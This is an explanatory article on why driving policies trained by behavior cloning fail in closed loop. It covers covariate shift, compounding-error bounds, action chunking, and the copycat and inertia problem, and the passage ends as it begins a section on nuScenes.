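# How a self-driving car's own actions change what its sensors see, and why learned driving policies fail because of it

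## How does a car's steering change what its sensors see next?

A self-driving car reads its sensors and adjusts its steering, throttle and brakes many times a second. In many current systems, a neural network does most of this by turning sensor input into a steering and speed command, or into a short planned path. This learned function is the car's *policy*. Engineers usually build it by recording people driving and training the network to imitate them. The NVIDIA survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* describes this as the dominant approach.

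A car's cameras move with it, so their view shifts when the car turns or drifts toward the edge of its lane. Each steering command therefore affects the next image, which the policy uses to choose its next command. If a policy trained to imitate human drivers steers slightly wrong, it soon has to work from views that careful drivers rarely produced, and its training recordings contain little about what to do there. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces the first report of this weakness, which still affects current policies, to Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, a van that a neural network steered in the late 1980s.

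### Once round the loop

Take a car with a single forward camera that delivers 20 images a second. An image reaches the policy, which computes a steering and speed command. The actuators, meaning the devices that turn the front wheels and work the throttle and brakes, carry the command out. A twentieth of a second later the car is a meter further on, perhaps pointing in a slightly different direction, and the camera takes the next image from there. Three equations describe the cycle:

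o_t = h(s_t)

a_t = π(o_t)

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

The subscript t counts the steps. The state s_t is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next: the car's position, heading, speed and front-wheel angle, the shape of the road, and what the other traffic is doing. The function h represents the sensor. It turns the state into an observation o_t, here the camera image, which leaves out much of the state, such as whatever is behind a truck. The policy π turns the observation into an action a_t. The function f, the dynamics, takes the current state and the action and gives the state one step later. Applying h to that new state gives the next observation. Radar and laser scanners fit the same scheme because they are also mounted on the car.

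The function f needs small changes to describe real systems. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, the action is a series of waypoints, which are points the car should pass in the next few seconds. A separate controller converts them into throttle and steering, so f includes the controller. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for delayed steering and wind, which can make the same command from the same position lead to different places. Theorists therefore often replace f with a probability for each possible next state, P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

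Engineers often model the car's own motion with the kinematic bicycle model, which appears in a convenient form in *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (2020). The model treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel and assumes that the tires do not slip. The state consists of two position coordinates, the speed v and the heading θ. The action consists of an acceleration a and a front-wheel angle δ. If L is the distance between the axles, the car follows an arc with curvature κ = tan(δ)/L. During a step of duration dt, it travels a distance l = v·dt + ½·a·dt². Its heading changes by κl, and it moves sideways by (cos θ − cos(θ + κl))/κ, or by l·sin θ if the wheels are straight.

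Steering changes a car's heading, which in turn changes its position. If a policy turns the wheels slightly and then straightens them, the car keeps its new heading and continues to move sideways until another command turns it back. In a car with 2.7 m between its axles, traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph), even a wheel angle of 0.27 degrees held for half a second changes the heading by one degree.

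### One degree at 20 meters per second

Suppose a car with such an error is in the middle of a 3.6 m lane on a straight road. Its wheels are straight, but it points one degree to the right of the lane's direction. At 20 m per second, it drifts sideways at 20 × sin 1°, or about 0.35 m per second. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so without a correction its right side reaches the line after about 2.6 seconds, about 52 m down the road.

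Perspective determines how the lane looks from the car during those 2.6 seconds. The lane lines seem to meet at a vanishing point, and *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, a chapter of an open course on self-driving software, demonstrates that this point moves when the camera turns left or right but stays put when the camera only shifts sideways. The slant of the lines behaves the other way round. Li and Chen (2010), in *Relative contributions of optic flow, bearing, and splay angle information*, give the angle between a lane line and the vertical in the image as

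S = arctan( X / (H · cos E) )

where X is the sideways distance from the viewer to the line, H is the height of the viewer's eye and E is the angle between the vehicle and the path. For an E of one degree the cosine is 0.9998. The heading error therefore leaves the slants practically alone, and they change only as the car moves across the lane. For a camera in the middle of the car, 1.5 m above the road, the formula gives these values:

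| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 s | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Distance from lane center | 0 m | 0.45 m | 0.9 m |
| Slant of the left line | 50° | 56° | 61° |
| Slant of the right line | 50° | 42° | 31° |

At the start, the image is almost what a well-centered driver would see. Both lane lines slant equally, and only the vanishing point has moved, about 15 pixels to the left in an image that is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Midway, the vanishing point is displaced by the same amount, but the right line has become steeper and the left line flatter. By the end, the right line slants 31 degrees from vertical and the left line 61. Li, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Use of target drift in heading judgments*, state the same rule for human observers, that equal slants mean the observer is in the middle of the path, and a left slant that grows while the right one shrinks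 means a drift to the right.

The first sign to appear is therefore the faint one. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people could judge, from the motion of the scene alone, whether they were heading left or right of a target to within about one degree. Human drivers also drift. *Influence of Hemianopic Visual Field Loss on Visual Motor Control* describes driving as a task in which crosswinds, bumps, tire imbalance and lapses of attention keep moving the car off its line, and the driver keeps bringing it back by eye. Li and Chen had volunteers steer a simulated vehicle with a joystick while random pushes changed its position and heading. When the display included lane edges, the volunteers relied mainly on the slant of those edges.

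A policy can also correct the drift. At 20 images a second, it issues about 52 commands before the car reaches the line, and a few that steer left would be enough. A correction changes what the sensors see next, just as an error does. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested current policies in photorealistic simulators and found that errors do build up on straight road, but that most policies steer a drifting car back. At junctions, a heading error of a few degrees can be enough to fail a turn. The car in the example leaves its lane only if the policy keeps responding to the displaced and lopsided views with "straight ahead", and training on recordings can produce a policy that does this.

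### What the recordings contain

*Behavior cloning* is supervised training of a policy to reproduce an expert's actions on recorded inputs. The expert is the driver the policy imitates, usually a person but sometimes a program. Each training example pairs an image with the command the expert gave at that moment. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of a loss ℓ, such as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's.

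Training of this kind is *open loop*. The network produces a command, the training procedure scores it, and the next image comes from the recording regardless of the command. Testing on recordings is also open loop. In *closed loop*, on the road or in a simulator, the car carries out the command and the next image depends on the result. A *rollout* is one stretch of closed-loop driving by a policy. The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering, where an open-loop controller ignores the measured effect of its actions. Driving researchers use "open loop" a little differently. In their open-loop tests, the policy does receive images, but its output doesn't affect them.

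Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the difference into a notation that is still useful. Let a policy π drive from the first step. At any later step the car could be in many states, some likely and some not, and these likelihoods form a distribution. The average of these distributions over T steps is d_π, the state distribution of the policy. The expert has a state distribution as well; call it d_expert. A good driving policy has a small loss on the states that it reaches by its own driving:

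choose π to minimize the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π

Behavior cloning solves a different problem:

choose π to minimize the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_expert

(Ross and colleagues write the policy as a function of the state, but with a camera the policy receives only the image h(s).) In the upper formula, π determines both the commands and the states in which those commands count. Changing the network's weights therefore also changes the situations it must handle. Nobody can calculate d_π for a real car in real traffic, as Ross and colleagues note for systems with unknown and complex dynamics, so the only way to sample it is to let the policy drive.

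In the one-degree example, d_expert puts nearly all its weight on cars near the middle of the lane that point along it, and the small remainder on slight drifts and corrections. A car that is 0.45 m off center and still pointing outward is rare in d_expert, because most people would have started to steer back by then. A policy with a slight pull to the right reaches that state often. The recorded examples of small offsets don't necessarily help, because a person who is 10 cm off center will usually drive straight on, so the network often learns not to correct small offsets.

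Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*, which occurs when the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the correct response to each input stays the same. When the car is 0.45 m to the right of center, steering left is correct both in the recording and on the road, but the training data contain few such cases. Moving from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left would involve more than covariate shift, because the correct response to the same view of the road would also change.

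The theory of supervised learning usually assumes that samples are independent and come from the same distribution in training and in use. If that holds, a low error on held-out recordings, which the engineers kept out of training, implies a low error in use. It does not hold in driving, because each image depends on the previous command, so the samples are not independent, and the images in use come from d_π instead of d_expert. The lack of independence alone would be tolerable. Neighboring frames of any recorded drive are nearly identical, but training still works well enough if the engineers shuffle the frames and record many different drives. The change of distribution is the more serious problem, because held-out recordings of the expert also come from d_expert, so engineers cannot use them to detect it.

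Small mistakes can then lead to *compounding error*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the policy departs slightly from what the expert would do and reaches a less familiar state, where it is less accurate and departs further. How quickly the error grows depends on the assumptions made, but it can drastically affect a real lane-keeping system. Goff and colleagues at the driver-assistance company comma.ai ran a policy trained only by imitation through 24 closed-loop lane-centering tests, and it passed 5. A policy trained in a simulator, where its own output moved the car, passed all 24.

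### Changes that the car does not cause

Snow, an unfamiliar city or a new model of camera also gives a policy inputs that differ from its training data, and these changes can be covariate shifts in the full sense. However, the car's steering does not cause them, so engineers can record human drivers in snow, for example, and add the recordings to the training data. This remedy fails for the states a policy reaches through its own steering, because a person who drives well does not reach them and each retrained policy reaches a somewhat different set.

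Changing the simulator is also an outside shift. Five of the policies that Gao and colleagues tested had a home simulator, one on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these policies passed 64% of the turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. Some of the gap may exist because developers picked the version of a policy that scored best in its home simulator. The policies steered their own cars in all three simulators, so the presence of the loop alone cannot explain the gap.

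A fault that steering did not cause can still change what the camera sees next by changing how the car steers. In a simulation from *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, the camera pointed 4 degrees off straight ahead both sideways and vertically, while the lane-keeping software assumed perfect alignment. The car left the middle of the lane and settled about 40 cm to one side. When the software had the correct angles, the car stayed within about 5 cm of the center, apart from one brief disturbance. The camera's angle on the car never changed, but the misalignment biased the path that the software computed, and the car moved over until, presumably, the offset in its view balanced the bias. The error stopped growing because this controller responded to being off center.

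A closed-loop failure in a new city may therefore have either cause, or both, and counting failures does not separate them. To isolate the part the policy causes, a tester can hold the road, weather and camera fixed and compare the policy's error in states the expert reached with its error in states the policy reached itself.

### Three channels of feedback

In the example of the drifting car, steering affects the input only by changing the viewpoint. The command moves the car, and the cameras move with it. Spencer and colleagues describe this as the indirect route from one action to the next, since the action affects the input through the car's dynamics.

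The car's actions affect the policy's inputs more directly when those inputs include the car's own motion. Many policies receive the *ego state*, meaning the car's speed, acceleration and recent motion, alongside the images, and some also receive their own previous command. Light braking hardly changes the camera image within a twentieth of a second, but it immediately changes the measured acceleration, which the policy uses to compute its next command. Such inputs have benefits, including smoother driving, but they also allow a policy to copy its own past motion. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a case in which additional ego-state inputs reduced closed-loop performance by nearly 10 percentage points.

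The remaining channel is other road users, who react to the car. Goff and colleagues point out that a swerve may make a neighboring driver respond. If the car in the example drifts toward the right-hand line with another car beside it, the driver there may brake or move over, and the policy's next images will show that reaction to its mistake. In the equations, f includes these reactions because the state includes everyone else on the road. The reactions in the recordings, however, are to the expert's driving. The NVIDIA researchers accordingly list poor interactive behavior, along with covariate shift and compounding error, among the results of training in open loop and driving in closed loop. Simulators do not always reproduce these reactions. Under *log replay*, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the tested car does, so the car in the next lane keeps its recorded speed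 and path even if the policy drifts into it.

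## How fast can small errors grow once the policy drives itself?

Some policies steer a drifting car back to its line, while others let the error grow. Theorists have calculated how much damage a small error can do while the policy is driving, and their answers range from a fixed offset to exponential growth. The answers differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about recovery, meaning what happens to an error after it occurs.

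### Counting mistakes

The simplest results treat driving as a series of choices between a few options. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) uses the example of a policy that can only "steer left" or "steer right". At each step, it either agrees with the expert or makes a mistake. Let ε be the average probability of a mistake in the states the expert reaches. Engineers can estimate ε from held-out recordings, and it is rarely zero. There may be too few recordings, or training may fail to find the best network of its type, which *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls optimization error.

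Over a drive of T steps, one would hope for about Tε mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that behavior cloning comes with a much weaker guarantee. Suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane, and let J be the expected total cost of the drive. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

To see where the square comes from, suppose the policy and the expert start in the same state under the same conditions. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, so ε applies to both. The probability that they diverge at some point in the drive is at most Tε. After that, the policy may be in states the expert never reached, and ε doesn't measure its errors there. In the worst case, the policy incurs the full cost at every remaining step, for at most T steps. Multiplying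 Tε by T gives the bound.

A better proof could not remove the quadratic factor, because Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the cost of the cloned policy is (1 − εT)·J(expert) + T²ε. With probability εT, the policy goes wrong at the first step and incurs a cost of 1 at each of the T steps. Otherwise it drives as well as the expert. The error probability of εT at the first step adds only ε to the average error rate, because the average is taken over all T steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites this result as proof that the quadratic factor is the best possible for behavior cloning in general.

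Ross and colleagues give a second example, which they take from a 2006 analysis by Kääriäinen. A program predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. In training, the previous item is always correct. In use, the program receives its own last output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The same formula describes a very simple program. Suppose there are two symbols, the correct one never changes, and the program copies whichever symbol it sees, except that with probability ε it slips and outputs the other. After a slip it goes on copying the wrong symbol until it slips again. With one slip per 1,000 steps on average, the numbers are as follows:

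| Steps | Time at 20 images a second | Mistakes if slips did not feed back (Tε) | Expected mistakes | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 s | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 s | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 s | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

At first, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the number of mistakes. Later the growth slows, since the program can't be wrong more than about half the time. At 1,000 steps the upper bound on mistakes equals the number of steps, so it no longer rules anything out.

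Bagnell describes the same kind of failure in a racing video game, where a policy computed the steering from the screen image. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, so it had not simply memorized the recordings, but it still averaged three to four failures per lap. More recordings of the teacher did not fix this. Bagnell also warns that T should be read as the number of steps over which a single mistake can keep having effects, rather than the length of a whole trip. An hour of driving at 20 images a second has 72,000 steps, but if the car is always back on its line within three seconds of a mistake, the relevant T is about 60.

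### What one mistake costs

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a better bound. They ask how much a single wrong action costs if the expert takes the wheel immediately afterward. Let u be the largest such extra cost, over all the states the policy reaches and all the actions it could take there. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

In this formula, ε is the policy's error rate in the states that it reaches by its own driving.

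The proof compares two drives that differ only in who controls step t. In one, the policy handles the first t steps and the expert handles the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. Both cars arrive at step t in the same states because the policy has driven them there. If the policy and the expert would choose the same action at step t, the two drives have the same total cost. Otherwise, their total costs differ by at most u. Repeating the comparison for every t leads from a drive that the expert handles alone to one that the policy handles alone. The expected number of mistakes is Tε, so the extra cost adds up to at most uTε.

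On an empty, straight road, u is small because an attentive driver who takes over a car pointing one degree to the right can return it to its line in a second or two. Next to a concrete barrier, one bad command may leave the driver unable to recover. There u can be as large as T, so the bound becomes quadratic again. Ross and colleagues show that if the effect of a mistake fades exponentially at a rate δ per step while the expert drives, u is of the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)). If a tenth of the effect disappears at every step, u is about 10 steps' worth of cost, however long the drive.

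However, u depends on the road and the expert, so a small u doesn't mean that the policy has learned to recover. In the two-symbol example, an expert who knows the correct symbol would output it immediately after taking over, so u is 1. The program nevertheless makes 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. Its error rate is 0.001 in the expert's states and 0.047 in its own, and with the second rate as ε, the bound uTε is exactly 4.7. Engineers can measure only the first rate from recordings of the expert. To lower the second, they need the expert's answers in states that the policy has reached, which DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects.

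### From mistakes to centimeters

Real steering is a matter of degree, and a policy that is 0.1 degrees off has not made the same mistake as one that is 10 degrees off. Control engineers therefore follow the size of the error instead of counting mistakes. The simplest model has one number, the car's sideways offset e from its proper line:

e_{t+1} = ρ·e_t + b

Here b is the new error that the policy adds at each step, and ρ is the factor by which the old error changes. If the car starts on its line and b is 1 cm, the offset develops like this:

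| | After 1 s (20 steps) | After 2.5 s (50 steps) | After 5 s (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 9 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| ρ = 1 | 20 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| ρ = 1.05 | 33 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |

With ρ = 0.9, the offset levels off at b/(1 − ρ), or 10 cm, where the policy removes 1 cm of error per step and adds 1 cm. With ρ = 1, the old error stays and the new errors add up, so a car with 0.9 m to spare reaches the lane line after 4.5 seconds. With ρ = 1.05, it gets there after 1.75 seconds. The 26 m only shows how quickly the formula grows, since the car would have left the road long before. After one second the three cars are still within 25 cm of one another, although only the car with ρ = 0.9 will stay in its lane.

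The value of ρ depends on both the car and the policy. In this model, a car that receives no correction keeps its offset, so ρ is 1. If the policy removes a tenth of the offset at each step, ρ is 0.9. If it misjudges an unfamiliar view and steers slightly outward when the car is off center, ρ is above 1. The offset also grows if the policy overcorrects, steering back by more than twice the offset at every step. In that case ρ is below −1, and the car swings from side to side, farther each time.

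A model of an actual car needs at least one more variable, the car's heading. In the bicycle model, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 2.7 m between its axles turns by about 0.37 degrees per second if its front-wheel angle is off by a constant twentieth of a degree. If nothing corrects the error, the car is 6 cm off its line after one second, 26 cm after two and just over a meter after four. The offset grows with the square of time, which is fast enough to cause an accident but isn't exponential. Growth is exponential only if the policy reacts to its own error in a way that enlarges it.

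### Must imitation from recordings go wrong?

Researchers disagree about how often errors must grow this way when a policy learns only from recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that a longer horizon, meaning more steps, does not harm a policy trained with log loss in some settings. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took.

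The two results measure different things, so this one need not contradict the tight T²ε bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) helps reconcile them with a more general inequality, in which the extra cost is at most B·Tε, where B is the largest cost that can still lie ahead at any point. If every step can cost 1, B equals T and the bound is again T²ε. If the whole drive can cost at most 1, say for a crash that ends it, B is 1 and the extra cost is at most Tε. Tε also limits the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive. Log loss summed over a recording addresses that probability directly, because it measures how likely the policy was to produce the entire recorded drive. With enough data, the probability of a departure can become small even for long drives.

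Simchowitz and colleagues object that the argument requires the policy to match the expert exactly most of the time, which is possible for a program that predicts words or chess moves but not for a network that outputs a steering angle. If the network misses the expert's angle by a thousandth of a degree at every step, it counts as wrong every time, so ε is 1 and neither T²ε nor Tε is any use to an engineer. They prove that in a simple case, where a program learns a function of one variable from n exact samples, its average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n while its probability of being exactly right stays at zero. Dividing the steering range into bins would make exact matches possible again, but it would leave a rounding error that can also compound.

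Their own result is much darker. They consider systems that are stable in a strong sense. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k≤t} C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u′_k‖

In words, two runs with the same commands move closer together, and the effect of a single different command dies out. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this both for the system on its own and for the system with the expert in control. They also assume that the expert acts smoothly and without randomness. Even so, they construct a family of such systems in which imitation fails badly. Let ε_n be the error on the expert's states that a good learner can reach with n recordings. Any method that learns from the recordings alone and returns a smooth, simple policy has, on at least one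 system in the family, an extra cost of at least

constant × 1.05^H × ε_n

where H is the number of steps, until the cost reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. "Simple" means that the policy either has no randomness or adds noise that doesn't depend on the state. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The learning method makes no difference. The result covers behavior cloning and also methods that know the true cost of every action, as long as they never try anything out in the system.

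Imitating a stabilizing expert can produce an unstable policy even when the system is stable on its own. The proof uses two systems with different dynamics and different experts, whose recordings are identical because both experts stay on a line where the systems behave alike. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies a small deviation from the line by 1.4 + a in one system and by −0.9 + a in the other, where a is the policy's response to the deviation. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in the second only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value works for both, and the recordings contain no deviations from which to tell the two systems apart. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but copying the expert on the line cancels the interaction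 that keeps the uncontrolled system stable.

If the system isn't stable on its own, the factor rises to 2^H, up to a ceiling. This holds for every policy that learns only from the recordings, including random ones and ones with a memory, provided that the system has enough state variables. At 20 steps a second, 2^H passes 1,000 after half a second. Both factors come from systems that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be difficult. Nobody has measured either factor on a road, and the theorems do not imply that every imitated controller diverges.

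### Ways around the exponential

In stable systems, several kinds of policy can avoid this error growth, as Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate with a one-variable problem. At each step, the system multiplies a deviation by either ρ or −ρ, with ρ greater than 1, and the policy doesn't know which. A policy with a clock can try the two possible corrections in turn, and one of them removes the deviation completely. A policy with a memory can work out the sign from how the system responded to its last command. A random policy can toss a coin between the corrections at every step. The chance that the deviation remains halves each time, but in the rare cases where it does remain, it becomes very large. A fourth policy switches between the corrections in ever narrower bands around zero, which means it can't be smooth.

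These policies are artificial, but common methods in robotics share some of their features. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so its randomness can depend on the state. With *action chunking*, a policy outputs a series of actions and carries out several before reading its sensors again. Simchowitz and colleagues tried such methods on one of their difficult stable systems. Ordinary behavior cloning did badly, and its closed-loop error rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. The diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But purely random commands beat every learned policy over longer runs, because the system returned to its resting state by itself and the random commands did not react to its deviations.

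Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunks help. Suppose that a stable system shrinks a deviation to 90% at every step, but that each time the policy looks at its sensors, it responds badly and triples the deviation. If it looks at every step, the deviation explodes. If it looks only every 11 steps, the system has reduced the deviation to 31% by then, and tripling that still leaves less than there was before. A policy that makes the deviation 30 times as large needs chunks of 33 steps. In general the chunk has to be longer than

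log(K) / log(1/ρ)

where K is the factor by which the policy enlarges the deviation. The condition that Zhang and colleagues prove has this form, with K replaced by an expression that depends on the system's stability and on how sharply the policy reacts. When it holds, and the learned chunks fit a stable combination of policy and dynamics, the error in closed loop is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the run.

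Predicting a chunk of actions limits error growth only if the policy carries out the whole chunk, rather than just the first action. In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate, while the number of predicted actions mattered less. The arm had a low-level controller that moved it to each commanded position, which kept the system stable between observations. A simulated running robot had no such controller, and chunking severely hurt its performance.

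For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands when the system carries them out, but record the commands without the noise. The noise pushes the system slightly off its path, so the recordings also contain the expert's corrections. If half the recordings have noise and half do not, the closed-loop error is at most proportional to T times the error on the recordings, instead of growing exponentially. The clean half is necessary because noise also shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs would learn that shifted path. The proof assumes that the expert can stabilize the system and that the dynamics and the policies are smooth.

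Adding noise to the expert's commands works because a policy's errors also enter the system through its commands. Steering noise disturbs a car's position and heading in the same ways as steering errors do, and most strongly in the directions where errors grow fastest. The expert therefore demonstrates the most corrections where the policy needs them most. On the simulated running robot, noise alone matched methods that collect new expert labels over several rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth without added noise if the expert's recordings already scatter widely and evenly enough around the usual path, even when the system isn't stable on its own.

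### Which assumptions fit a car?

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the results that depend on exact matches apply only loosely to a car. They apply better when a policy chooses among a few maneuvers, such as staying in its lane or changing lanes. For steering within a lane, T²ε is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar states than as a number to calculate.

A car is not stable by itself in the sense of the formula above. Two cars that start half a meter apart and receive the same steering commands stay half a meter apart, and if their headings differ by one degree, they move further apart. In the condition for chunking, this corresponds to ρ = 1, so log(1/ρ) is zero and no chunk is long enough. Longer chunks of raw steering commands would only let the car drift further before the policy processes new sensor data. A controller that follows waypoints can help if the waypoints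 are fixed points on the road, because it then steers both cars onto the same line. If the policy gives the waypoints relative to the car and both cars receive the same path, they stay half a meter apart even if the controller follows the path perfectly.

A car is also easier than the systems in the proofs, where the learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the proofs depend on this, because a learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that stabilize the system. Engineers do know that turning the wheels left moves a car left, and they can use the bicycle model to estimate how much. Plain behavior cloning doesn't use this knowledge, but a simulator that moves the car according to the policy's output does. Engineers know much less about how a network's reading of the camera image changes as the car leaves its usual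 line, and how other drivers will react.

People also recover from small errors, so u is small on most open road. But their recordings cluster around the middle of the lane, without the wide, even spread that would protect plain behavior cloning. The exponential theorems therefore show that a low error on the recordings cannot guarantee that a cloned lane keeper will succeed, even with a good driver and a well-behaved car, but they do not imply that it will fail.

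What can provide a guarantee is the stability of the car and the learned policy together. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if this combination satisfies the formula with constants C and ρ, and if the policy's command changes at most L times as fast as its input, then the extra cost is at most

C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total error on the expert's states. The factor doesn't depend on the length of the drive. With C and L equal to 1, it is 30 for ρ = 0.9 and 300 for ρ = 0.99, so a policy that corrects sluggishly leaves far more room for error even though it is stable.

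A policy may also be stable only near the center of the lane. Suppose it removes a tenth of the offset at each step while the car is within 40 cm of the center, where the recordings are plentiful, but steers slightly outward beyond that. A constant error of 1 cm per step then leaves the car 10 cm off center indefinitely. An error of 5 cm per step would leave it 50 cm off center, but the car passes 40 cm first, and the offset then keeps growing. A gust of wind that moves the car half a meter has the same effect. A tester can find this limit by starting the car at increasing distances from the center and measuring how much of the offset remains a second later.

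## Why do driving policies learn to copy their own past motion?

A policy that keeps its lane can still start, stop or slow down at the wrong time. One reason is that its inputs include the ego state (the car's speed and acceleration), which results from the policy's own earlier commands.

Drivers change what they are doing much less often than a camera takes images. Suppose a driver switches between throttle and brake once every 10 seconds, and a policy receives 20 images a second together with the previous command. If the policy ignores the images and repeats the previous command, it agrees with the driver in 199 of every 200 frames, so its error rate on held-out recordings is 0.5%. On the road, the previous command is the policy's own, so the policy keeps repeating its first command and never switches.

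A policy that copies its past motion can look accurate on recorded driving because the human driver's actions keep updating its input. When the driver brakes, the next frame's input shows braking, and the policy copies it a twentieth of a second late. When the policy drives by itself, no human brakes first, so it has no braking to copy. Researchers call this the *copycat problem* or the *inertia problem*. Spencer and colleagues list reports of it going back to 2006, first for steering and later for braking, where a car that begins to brake tends to keep braking. In their example, a car approaches a yellow light. A human driver considers the timing of the light and any pedestrians, but the policy has learned mainly to continue what it was doing, so one mistaken touch of the brake can grow into a full stop.

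### A stopped car that stays stopped

A recording of a 30-second red light contains 600 frames in which the speed is zero and the driver does not press the throttle. When the light turns green, the driver presses the throttle and the car starts moving within a few frames. The rule "no throttle at zero speed" is therefore wrong only a few times in 600.

A policy that gives no throttle whenever its speed is zero waits correctly at a red light. When the light turns green, the image changes but the speed is still zero, so the policy gives no throttle, the car stays still, and the same thing happens at the next frame. A stationary car also gets less evidence of its error than a drifting car does, because its view stays the same until something around it moves, while the drifting car's view of the lane becomes increasingly lopsided.

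In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured how often a learned driving policy stops and doesn't start again. They tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right". It was trained to imitate a program that knew the exact map and the position of every car and pedestrian. Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 episodes at each of three traffic levels, and an episode fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time. They blamed inertia for a failure if the car stood still without throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time ran out.

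Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of episodes that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data. Most of the best results came from only 10 hours. Their explanation is that extra driving mostly repeats the most common behavior, so the variety of the data grows too slowly. The random seed also affected how policies failed. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop even when there was no threat.

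Removing the speed input would create another problem, because a policy with a single image cannot tell whether it should speed up or slow down to reach a given speed. Codevilla and colleagues kept the input and gave the network an additional task, which was to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visible cues such as free road, curves and traffic lights. The average success rates over three runs were as follows:

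| Traffic | Training town and weather, without speed prediction | With it | New town and weather, without speed prediction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

These rates count every kind of failure, so the improvement may not come only from reducing inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that stopped and failed to start moving again.

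### A car that brakes too late

The same habit is more dangerous at higher speeds. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another car at the same speed, and the car in front brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². If the follower brakes equally hard after a delay of τ seconds, it stops with 30 − 20τ meters to spare, which is 10 m for a one-second delay and zero for a delay of 1.5 seconds.

Only 10 frames separate the safe stop from the collision. In ten minutes of recorded driving, which is 12,000 frames, errors in those 10 add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. A test on recordings may not show the delay at all, because the recorded driver slows down on time and the falling speed leads the policy to predict more braking. In closed loop, the speed stays at 20 m/s until the policy itself brakes. After that, copying helps, because the measured deceleration leads the policy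 to keep braking.

Developers still design against this failure. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research group KE:SAI's account of training an open driving policy, states that extrapolating the current speed explains most of the future speed in ordinary driving, and that a policy that learns to do this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

### Good scores without a camera

A policy that copies its own past motion can even match policies that process camera images, if the test uses recordings. The clearest demonstrations come from nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Planners tested on it predict the car's path over the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from the human driver's path.

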